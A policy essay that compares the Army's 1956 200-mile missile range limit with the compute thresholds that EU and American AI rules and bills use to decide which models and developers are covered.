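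The Army arrested Nickerson in January 1957 and drew up 18 charges, including one of lying under oath about what he had distributed. The University of Alabama in Huntsville's guide to his papers, *Colonel John C. Nickerson Collection*, reports that in June the Army dropped the perjury and Espionage Act charges and Nickerson pleaded guilty to 15 lesser ones. He received a mild sentence of a year's suspension, a $1,500 fine and a reprimand. He spent the suspension inspecting construction in the Panama Canal Zone and later returned to work as an ordnance officer.

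The university's guide describes Wilson's order as transferring the *development* of long-range missiles to the Air Force, but Nickerson's agency kept developing Jupiter throughout the affair.

Nickerson broke secrecy rules, but he didn't break the range limit or conceal a missile that exceeded it. The whole department knew about Jupiter. He was lobbying illegally against the order, and closer inspection of the Army's missiles would not have stopped him.

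It is less clear whether Nickerson acted alone. University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Article from Missiles and Rockets publication* summarises a February 1957 report of the "prevailing opinion" that people very high up in the Army were making him a scapegoat. *Missiles and Rockets* was reporting an opinion, and it was hardly a neutral source, since its managing editor had received the papers. The Army's energetic recovery of the copies suggests that its leaders disapproved of the leak, although any senior officer who had encouraged Nickerson would have wanted them back just as quickly.

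### Little sign of avoidance

There is little evidence of new Army projects with ranges just under 200 miles, which should have appeared if the Army's engineers had been trimming designs to fit the rule. Redstone's range was close to the limit, but it came from decisions made more than five years before Wilson issued his memorandum. In February 1951 the Army told the engineers to plan for a payload of 6,900 pounds, more than twice the heaviest warhead they had been considering, and to accept whatever range the available engines would allow with that payload. The Army's plan that year set an objective of 180 nautical miles, or 207 statute miles.

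One reason no such missiles appeared is that engineers needed years to design a missile, and the President was questioning the limit within nine months of the order. The Army also had little reason to want one. It already had Redstone, with about that range, but it had no missile that could fly 500 miles.

A ban on satellite work provides a better example of relabelling. In May 1956 the Defense Department told the Army not to plan on launching satellites with Jupiter or Redstone. In June 1957 an Army staff officer told Medaris that the department wanted to know how his agency had got money for satellites. Medaris replied that the agency's Jupiter-C rockets were for re-entry tests, which study how a warhead survives its return through the atmosphere. This was true, and in August the Army recovered a scaled-down nose cone from one of the tests. But the rocket needed only one more stage to put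 a satellite into orbit.

### A request for 500 miles

In the summer of 1957 Wilson publicly reaffirmed the limit on Army missiles, and the Army appealed to the President. It asked for authority to replace Redstone's liquid fuel with a solid propellant, which it expected to raise the range to 400 or 500 miles. "Actually the whole proposition seems sensible to me," Eisenhower wrote in a diary entry of 5 August that Deveraux quotes, noting that the Army would only have to pay for the change of fuel. He suggested that Taylor see Wilson at once and say that he came on the President's instructions.

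Eisenhower had asked in March 1956 how the Army would see what a 1,500-mile missile hit, and he had repeated the doubt in public in May 1957. The Army now answered that it would depend completely on the Air Force to find the targets and report the results, and Eisenhower recorded this without complaint. The same answer would have worked for Jupiter, so it cannot fully explain his change of attitude. The price probably mattered, since the Army was asking to modify a missile it already had. A 500-mile missile was also much easier to connect with troops on a battlefield than one that could reach the Soviet Union from an allied country.

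A week later, on 12 August, Secretary Brucker and General Lyman Lemnitzer, the Army's vice chief of staff, put the case to Eisenhower and senior defence officials. They said the Army definitely needed a 500-mile missile, "not so much to reach out into the enemy territory" as to support troops at the front from well to the rear, where the missile would be safer.

This argument was shrewd because it was consistent with Wilson's purpose and was directed only at the range limit he used as a proxy. The Army could place a launcher well to the rear and still fire only at the targets Wilson allowed, but it would need a missile with a longer range than his limit permitted. However, the proposal included nothing to keep the launcher in the rear.

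Eisenhower sided with the Army. According to Deveraux, he said that planning and evaluating weapons was the Defense Department's business, but that "no service should feel that it is restricted within a rigid range ceiling". He also acknowledged that the Air Force had not put much emphasis on tactical air support and that missiles might supplement it. The Air Force had based much of its case for the limit on the claim that interdiction was already its job, but the President was now less sure that it was giving that job enough attention.

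### Wilson's alternative

At a meeting on 16 August, Wilson told Eisenhower he felt that the Army should go ahead with the modified Redstone if there were enough money. But Redstone was becoming obsolete, and according to the State Department record, he "tends to choke" on developing it further. He recommended a new missile instead, which would have two solid-fuel stages, weigh perhaps 10,000 to 15,000 pounds and be easy to move. He said it could be a good missile for the 200-mile range, but he didn't know whether engineers could extend its range to 500.

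Wilson, who had imposed the limit, made this proposal himself. If the Army had made it, an Air Force officer might reasonably have called it avoidance, because the missile would have met the limit when the department approved it but might later have more than doubled its range. Wilson may have wanted a compromise that kept his rule in place, or he may have thought a new missile was better value than an old one.

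Wilson's arguments in the record are about money, which was very short. He never argues there that the Army should stop at 200 miles. In July Quarles, who had proposed the limit and was now Deputy Secretary of Defense, had told the National Security Council that the country could not afford all its missile programmes. Wilson had said that missiles should take no more than a tenth of the defence budget. Deveraux puts their share in 1955 and 1956 at a fifth.

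Wilson also disputed the Army's cost estimate for the 500-mile missile, which he thought was too optimistic because it left out the warheads. The services had not counted them because the Atomic Energy Commission supplied and paid for them. Wilson would now require everyone to include them. Eisenhower accepted the new accounting, then repeated that nobody should take a good weapon away from the Army merely because it could fire more than 200 miles.

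Eisenhower still did not order Wilson to approve one. He said cost and procurement were not matters for the President. Deveraux sees this as an example of Eisenhower's habit of letting his Secretary of Defense decide and his reluctance to overrule him. So for two months Wilson left in place a rigid limit that the President opposed.

### McElroy's decision and Pershing

Wilson left office on 8 October 1957. His successor, Neil McElroy, who had run Procter and Gamble, met Eisenhower on 14 October. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* for that day covers the Army's missile in three sentences. Somebody raised a longer-range Redstone. Eisenhower understood that the Joint Chiefs had been arguing about it, and he thought the Army should go ahead if it could show that the cost was reasonable. McElroy indicated he would do this now.

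The Army eventually got a different missile. On 7 January 1958, the Defense Department authorised the Army's missile agency to develop a solid-propellant missile to replace Redstone, according to *The Pershing Missile*, a history by Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer's successor.

Lethbridge's *Pershing I Fact Sheet* describes the result as a mobile missile with two solid-fuel stages and a range of 460 miles. Except for its range, it resembled the missile Wilson had suggested in August. Pershing was first called "Redstone-S", according to *Pershing 1*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, so officials may not have clearly separated the two projects.

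The Army was also considering a longer-range missile before the limit existed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Pershing 1*, the Army's research chief asked for a feasibility study of such a missile on 31 October 1956, 26 days before Wilson signed his memorandum. The page gives a required range of 500 nautical miles and a "minimum" of 750, which must be a slip, but both figures are far above 200 miles. Wilson's order permitted limited feasibility studies of longer-range missiles, so the Army could lawfully continue this one and had earlier work to draw on when the policy changed. The Martin Company received a contract on 28 March 1958, and the first Pershing flew in February 1960.

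### Why the limit gave way

| Date | Event | Days since the memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| 26 November 1956 | Wilson issues the memorandum | 0 |
| 5 August 1957 | Eisenhower calls the Army's request sensible | 252 |
| 12 August 1957 | Eisenhower opposes a "rigid range ceiling" | 259 |
| 16 August 1957 | Wilson suggests a new two-stage missile | 263 |
| 4 October 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik | 312 |
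| 8 October 1957 | Wilson leaves office | 316 |
| 14 October 1957 | McElroy says he will act | 322 |
| 7 January 1958 | The department authorises the missile that became Pershing | 407 |

Eisenhower backed the Army's request for a longer-range missile 60 days before the Sputnik launch, so the launch can't explain his support, although McElroy agreed to the missile ten days after it. The Soviet Union's first test of an intercontinental missile can't explain his support either. The Soviets announced that test on 26 August, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff history for 1957 to 1960, and by then Eisenhower had stated his view at both August meetings.

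Sputnik may still have sped up the last step. According to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*, McElroy was inspecting Redstone Arsenal on the evening of the launch, so he heard the news among the Army's rocket engineers. The alarm also made it easier to spend money on missiles. However, the record of 14 October does not connect Sputnik with the longer-range Redstone, and the President's condition was still that the cost be reasonable.

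The change of Secretary explains the date better. Wilson had known the President's wishes since August but had not approved a 500-mile missile, and McElroy agreed to act six days after Wilson left. A new Secretary could also depart from the order without admitting a mistake. But Wilson's departure and Sputnik were only four days apart, so the dates alone are not enough to separate their effects. Sputnik did not cause the change of Secretary, because Wilson had planned by mid-August to hand over between late September and 10 October.

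Eisenhower said that military need persuaded him, but that need doesn't explain the timing, because the Army had wanted missiles with ranges of up to 750 miles since the early 1950s. By 1957, the Army had a cheaper way to get part of that range and a better argument about protecting its launchers.

Morale mattered too. On 16 August Eisenhower worried that the press would present the choice between Jupiter and Thor as "a cat and dog fight" that the Air Force had won. He said that if he could start again, he would give missiles to a single agency like the one that built the atomic bomb. In October he told McElroy that he would understand if the Secretary added a well-qualified Army man to his staff to improve attitudes in the Pentagon. A 500-mile missile would have been a fairly inexpensive way to console the Army for losing Jupiter, although Eisenhower never described it that way.

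Eisenhower also disliked how ceilings became rigid. At the October meeting, McElroy asked not to treat the $38 billion defence budget as a rigid limit. Eisenhower replied that he had never wanted it to be one. He said he had named the figure only because Wilson kept asking, and people then called it a rigid ceiling.

Most likely, a modest and seemingly inexpensive request won Eisenhower over in August, and McElroy's arrival turned his opinion into a decision. There is no sign that the publicity campaign or Nickerson's leak helped, as both were mainly about Jupiter, which the Army did not get back.

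### Did anyone rescind it?

The Army kept Redstone and lost only the prospect of operating Jupiter, but Lethbridge's fact sheet states that Wilson "stripped" the Army of all missiles with a range of 200 miles or more. The fact sheet also repeats the other popular claim about the memorandum, that the policy "was rescinded in 1958".

Lethbridge cites no document for the claim that the limit was formally rescinded in 1958. No dated order lifting it appears in the State Department's records of 16 August and 14 October, in Deveraux's account of the Army's campaign or in Trest's discussion of the memorandum. Such an order may exist, but the claim is unproven until someone produces it. The most likely place to find a reference to one is Robert Watson's *Into the Missile Age*, the official history of the Secretary of Defense's office for 1956 to 1960.

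The memorandum provided for exceptions only to the aircraft limits, and Trest reports that approvals for overweight observation and transport aeroplanes came almost immediately. But the missile limit was the Secretary's own order, so McElroy could approve Pershing, which exceeded it, without rescinding the limit.

His decision looks most like a waiver. The October record is about one missile, and Deveraux describes the Army as seeking an "exception" to the policy. Eisenhower's remark about rigid ceilings implied that range should not be the deciding factor for any missile, but he left the policy to the department. The waiver lasted. When the department later considered transferring the Army's missile agency to NASA, the civilian space agency, Eisenhower asked what would happen to Pershing, and McElroy replied that the Army could handle it, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of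 Conference with the President*.

The claim that the whole memorandum was rescinded in 1958 is even harder to support. Pershing did not affect Wilson's decisions on aircraft, air transport or air defence. The Air Force received Jupiter that same year, which shows that his IRBM ruling also held.

That ruling apparently still mattered in the 1970s, when the Army wanted a successor to Pershing. Pershing II could fly about 1,056 miles, more than twice as far as the original. CSIS's *Pershing 2* reports that this range required revisiting Wilson's 1956 decision. It cites *Development of Pershing II* (Shearer, 1980), an Army major's article in an artillery journal. According to FAS, the Deputy Secretary of Defense authorised advanced development on 7 March 1974. Spaceline's *Pershing II Fact Sheet* calls the missile the Army's first operational IRBM since the memorandum "stripped" the Army of Jupiter,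 although Jupiter was not operational in 1956.

CSIS does not explain who revisited the decision or what they changed. It says the decision gave the Air Force all ground-based missiles of medium range or longer, but Wilson had actually drawn one line at 200 miles and ruled separately on IRBMs. In CSIS's account, the first Pershing, with a range of 460 miles, was a short-range missile and raised no difficulty, while Pershing II did. If officials understood the rule this way by the 1970s, the working limit on Army missiles had risen to somewhere between 460 and 1,056 miles, perhaps without anyone writing down a new number.

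## Compute and benchmark thresholds in AI rules

Wilson derived his 200-mile limit by adding two battlefield distances. The officials who set compute thresholds for AI have explained their numbers less fully. They mostly picked a power of ten close to the training compute of the largest models at the time, and later drafters copied it. The European Union uses 10²⁵ FLOP, and nearly all American rules and bills use 10²⁶.

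The European and Californian thresholds are in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The United States has no federal threshold, because President Donald Trump's administration dropped the two it inherited and Congress has not passed another.

### Which side of 10²⁵?

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each training token fits "dense" models, in which every parameter helps to process every token. Qwen2.5-72B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024, is a dense model with 72.7 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens:

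6 × (7.27 × 10¹⁰) × (1.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released the same year, has 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The Qwen model's training compute is about a fifth below the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the Llama model's is nearly four times the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of AI models, gives the same totals. Alibaba would have crossed the threshold if it had trained its model on 23 trillion tokens.

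Many newer models are sparse, so each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only those belong in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, another Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. The correct total is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would wrongly give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold.

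The formula also covers only the main training run. The EU and California both count later training towards the total, so a developer just under a threshold can cross it by training a finished model further.

A developer can do this arithmetic from its own records, but an outsider often can't, because many companies publish neither figure. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the model's benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. When it tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen2.5-72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold, although the model's actual compute is below it.

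### The European Union: a presumption at 10²⁵

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets two levels of rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Every provider must document its model and publish a summary of the training data, with somewhat lighter requirements for open-source models. If a model has "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

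The EU AI Act uses training compute to help decide which models belong in its upper level, those with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes when its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Recital 112, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reprints, gives the provider two weeks to notify the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

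The provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). For example, a company whose expensive training run went badly might show that its model scored far below others of the same size. The Commission can reject the argument, and a provider whose model it has designated must wait six months before asking it to reconsider. Crossing the 10²⁵ threshold therefore puts the burden of proof on the provider, whereas Wilson's missile limit gave the Army no such way to argue for an exception.

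The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmarks and other evaluations of what it can do, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, and its number of registered end users.

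The European Commission has said that autonomy or tool use could be decisive for the models behind AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. That would let the Commission apply the rules to a capable model that needed little compute, but only after an official had examined it and made a decision.

The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act "initially" sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies made at the time. When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the best-known of these models was OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed it.

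The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes this figure as an "indicative criterion", which applies together with an ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech would not qualify, however much compute went into it. The Commission had used 10²² FLOP in a draft earlier that year.

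The Commission tied the 10²³ FLOP threshold to the compute typically needed to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the formula for dense models, a model of that size reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1. The billion-parameter figure comes from the Act's recitals, so the threshold has some derivation, but it is based on a view of what makes a model general and has no direct connection with danger.

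Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For Llama 3.1-405B, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more compute than most companies have ever used. When a developer distils a large model, using its output to train a smaller one, the compute used to train the large model counts towards the smaller one's total.

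The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The consolidated text of 27 July shows no change to Article 51, so the 10²⁵ presumption remains. It became enforceable on 2 August. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that since then the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrections. It can also fine a provider €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

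### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report to the government if they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation. Companies had to describe the training, how they were protecting the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the results of safety tests. The order did not forbid them to train or release any model.

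For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of DNA and proteins, the threshold was 10²³ operations. A third threshold applied to clusters of chips capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would need 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations.

Biden's order gave no reason for any of these figures. It told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and clusters had to be reported, and the figures were to serve as placeholders until then. Later drafters treated 10²⁶ as more than a placeholder.

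The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because of a fear that a small specialised model could help somebody design a pathogen. At least one existing model already exceeded it: xTrimoPGLM, a protein model that Chinese researchers described in mid-2023. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. No publicly known general model had reached the order's general threshold.

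Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, after it had been in force for 448 days. His party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, and he revoked 77 other presidential actions in the same document. The repeal came from a change of president, so we can't use it to judge whether 10²⁶ was a good threshold. We can learn little from the order's time in force either. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10²⁶. Companies may have reported training runs in progress, but the order ended before outsiders could see which models the threshold would cover.

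### The AI Diffusion Rule

In Biden's last week in office, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly limited exports of AI chips. It also required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast of how many models the thresholds will cover, calls these "controlled models". Developers could publish the weights of a model above the threshold without a licence.

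Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. The department complained that the rule burdened American companies and treated friendly countries as second-class. Neither complaint was about the threshold for weights, which had never taken practical effect.

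### California: a veto, then the same number

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered modified versions of these models if the modification took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters.

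According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an earlier version of the bill also covered a smaller model if its developer expected it to match what a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could do in 2024. This performance test was meant to allow for better training methods. A developer could also claim an exemption by explaining to a state agency why its model could not cause massive harm, much as a provider can contest the presumption in the EU. The final bill replaced the performance test with a cost test.

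Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly because of its threshold. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. Of the rules and bills that failed, this is the only one whose compute threshold clearly counted against it.

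Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations", including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Because integer operations count too, a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching to chips that do arithmetic in whole numbers. The duties begin when a developer starts training a model and intends to use that much compute on it.

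SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. All frontier developers must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. "Large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, because both exclude small specialised models. He probably signed SB 53 because it imposes lighter duties. Missing a dangerous model matters less in a law that mostly requires disclosure than in one that people might rely on to prevent disasters.

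### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill's threshold combined 10²⁶ operations with a training cost above $100 million, and it also covered models distilled from such models at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. They kept the 10²⁶ threshold but replaced the test of a developer's compute spending with SB 53's $500 million revenue test.

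The two laws still differ in places, such as their deadlines for reporting incidents. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, developers in New York have 72 hours, while California's deadline depends on the severity of the incident. CSIS traces the high American compute thresholds to Executive Order 14110. It also defines FLOPs as operations "per second", which is a common mistake, since both states count total operations.

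### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress kept Biden's compute threshold and added more tests of company size. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft added a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer, which the state laws had not included in theirs. In July the two representatives introduced a different bill, the FRONTIER Act.

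The US House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, then sorts developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains what each group would have to do, with larger developers also taking on the duties of smaller ones.

| Developer under the FRONTIER Act | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
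|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum | Report on new models and on safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk plan, with a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside body to assess its safety continuously |

The choice of test matters for young companies, which often spend heavily before they earn much. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year, spends $2 billion a year on AI and has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. California would not count it as large, so it would not have to publish a risk plan. The FRONTIER Act would count it as large, because over three years the developer earns $300 million and spends $6 billion.

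A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would apply frontier AI rules to companies whose yearly spending on AI research or compute passes a certain amount. Regulators would not have to classify every model, and accountants already know how to measure spending. But spending is an even less direct measure of danger than training compute, since a company can spend a great deal on AI without building anything dangerous.

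The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees. More generally, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. If the FRONTIER Act passed, it would override the parts of the California and New York laws that overlap with it.

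Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposes a lower threshold. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends covering developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ FLOP and that also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic bases these criteria on its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models". This reason is closer to a claim about risk than those behind the other thresholds, but Anthropic gives no calculation to support it. The framework adds that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and that a capability threshold may then make sense.

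In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said the draft represented the framework's proposals. If the draft uses the framework's scope, it would cover models at a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

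Critics of the draft mostly objected to provisions other than its compute threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that outside evaluators would need no licence and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before it could stop a dangerous model. Anthropic has since said it will revise the part that overrides state laws. A law with a low compute threshold can therefore still be weak, because the threshold determines only who is covered.

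The draft also sets a threshold for harm. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. The rules are meant to prevent harm on this scale, but nobody can tell from a training plan whether a model will cause it, so the drafters still needed a proxy to decide which developers to cover.

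### What the numbers were anchored to

Epoch AI's estimates make it possible to compare each threshold with the largest model the public knew about at the time.

| Rule or bill | Date of the text | Threshold (operations) | Largest model with an estimate at that date | Threshold ÷ largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10²⁶ | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 |
| EU AI Act | December 2023 | 10²⁵ | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.2 |
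| SB 1047 | August 2024 | 10²⁶ | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | 10²⁶ | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2 |
| SB 53 | September 2025 | 10²⁶ | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.2 or less |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | 10²⁶ | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.2 or less |

The last two rows are upper limits because Epoch AI's list ends in mid-2025, and developers have probably trained larger models since.

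The EU set its compute threshold low enough to cover the leading models. Biden's order set its threshold at nearly five times the compute used to train the largest model, which exempted everything on the market and covered only the next generation. Both choices make sense for their different purposes. American drafters then kept the 10²⁶ threshold as models grew, so although it had exempted every public model in 2023, it covered some existing ones by 2025.

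Copying an existing threshold lets a company that works in several states do one calculation for all of them, and legislators avoid a fight over a new figure. A round number also fits the available evidence reasonably well, since outside estimates of training compute are often wrong by a factor of two and a threshold of 3.7 × 10²⁵ would imply too much precision. However, adjacent powers of ten are far apart. Llama 3.1-405B falls between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so the EU presumes that it has systemic risk, while California does not count it as a frontier model.

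None of the official reasons for these numbers refers to a measurement showing that danger begins at those levels. Similarly, the official record of the missile limit has no study comparing 200 miles with other ranges. But Wilson had at least decided how far beyond the front the Army should strike, whereas no legislator has decided how much help with, say, a biological weapon is too much and then used that to set a compute threshold.

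### How many models exceed each threshold?

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be. It rates its estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 and gives no figure for eight, which it includes because of their performance and their developers' resources.

The best available figures for December 2026 are projections. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Steady growth from 33 to that range would put the present number around 50 to 80. This is a crude interpolation, and the two sources may count models differently.

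Far fewer models exceed 10²⁶. In the mid-2025 list, only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above that threshold, and Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed the threshold by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. It counts a model as notable if it is highly cited, widely used, expensive or otherwise important.

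By May 2025, Epoch AI had found at least 324 models trained with 10²³ FLOP or more, the EU's rough marker for a general-purpose model. Fewer than half of them were notable, so projections based on notable models would miss most models near this threshold.

None of these figures is a count of companies with legal duties. Epoch AI counts new training runs, and treats DeepSeek-V3 and the later R1 model built on it as one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their duties on developers, and a few companies make most of the largest models. The revenue tests exempt some of those companies from the heavier duties. In the EU, the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection. This list should be more reliable than outside estimates because providers have to report to the Commission.

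### Benchmarks without a passing score

None of the rules and bills described here imposes a legal duty based on a benchmark score alone. Article 51 of the AI Act mentions benchmarks as a way to evaluate high-impact capabilities but names no test or score. Annex XIII lists them as one of several considerations. The early version of SB 1047 came closer, but its standard was the expected performance of another model, and the legislature removed that standard.

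Compute is easier to write into law than a benchmark score. A legislator who named a benchmark would also have to specify the instructions, the tools and the number of attempts, and the test might no longer be meaningful a few years later.

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed an alternative, the Secure AI Act (S.5061), which has no compute threshold. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), it would cover models that do well on tasks that could seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health, and models that somebody could modify to reach that level. A board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would choose the tests and review them periodically. Developers of covered models would have to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release or face a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

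This would be a true capability threshold with legal force, and it could cover a small biological model that every 10²⁶ rule misses. But a developer could not tell from the bill whether its next model was covered. The clause on modified models makes this harder, since someone would have to judge what others might do to the model after release. King & Spalding thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended.

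Capability thresholds already have some legal effect in California through developers' own risk plans. A large developer must publish a plan that states the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and it violates the law if it doesn't follow that plan. The FRONTIER Act would extend this nationally. In both cases, the legislature sets the amount of compute at which the law applies to a developer, and the developer decides which capabilities require it to act.

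## How compute and benchmark thresholds are avoided or go out of date

A capable model can fall below a compute threshold for several reasons. Its developer may have kept the training run just under the threshold to escape the duties that apply above it, which is avoidance, or reported a false total, which is evasion. The threshold may also be obsolete because technology has changed what the number means, without anyone trying to get around it. An outsider who sees only the model often can't tell which happened.

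There is strong evidence that compute thresholds go out of date. Researchers have described ways to avoid the thresholds or misreport compute, but they have not documented a developer doing either. Developers have clearly worked to raise their benchmark scores, though to climb a leaderboard rather than to avoid a law.

### The argument in 2024

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended training compute as a first filter. A regulator would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then decide from tests and risk assessments what the developer must do. A developer can calculate a model's training compute cheaply before training or releasing it. The developer also can't easily reduce that compute, because with a given design and training method, less compute produces a less able model. Heim and Koessler thought benchmark scores were easier to manipulate,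 since a developer might lower a model's score on one test without giving up much ability.

Compute is related to risk only indirectly. It correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with what the model can do, which correlates with risk. Errors build up at each step. If each of the three correlations were 0.8 and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.5. That may be good enough for a filter when the mistake is to include a harmless model, because the developer only has to run some tests, but missing a dangerous model is a more serious mistake.

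Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that a fixed compute threshold would soon pick out the wrong models, because the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Small models often beat much larger ones. On one public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years.

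This evidence is weaker than it looks because parameter count doesn't measure training compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A model with 176 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens takes about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly half as much. A small model that outperforms a larger one may therefore have used more training compute.

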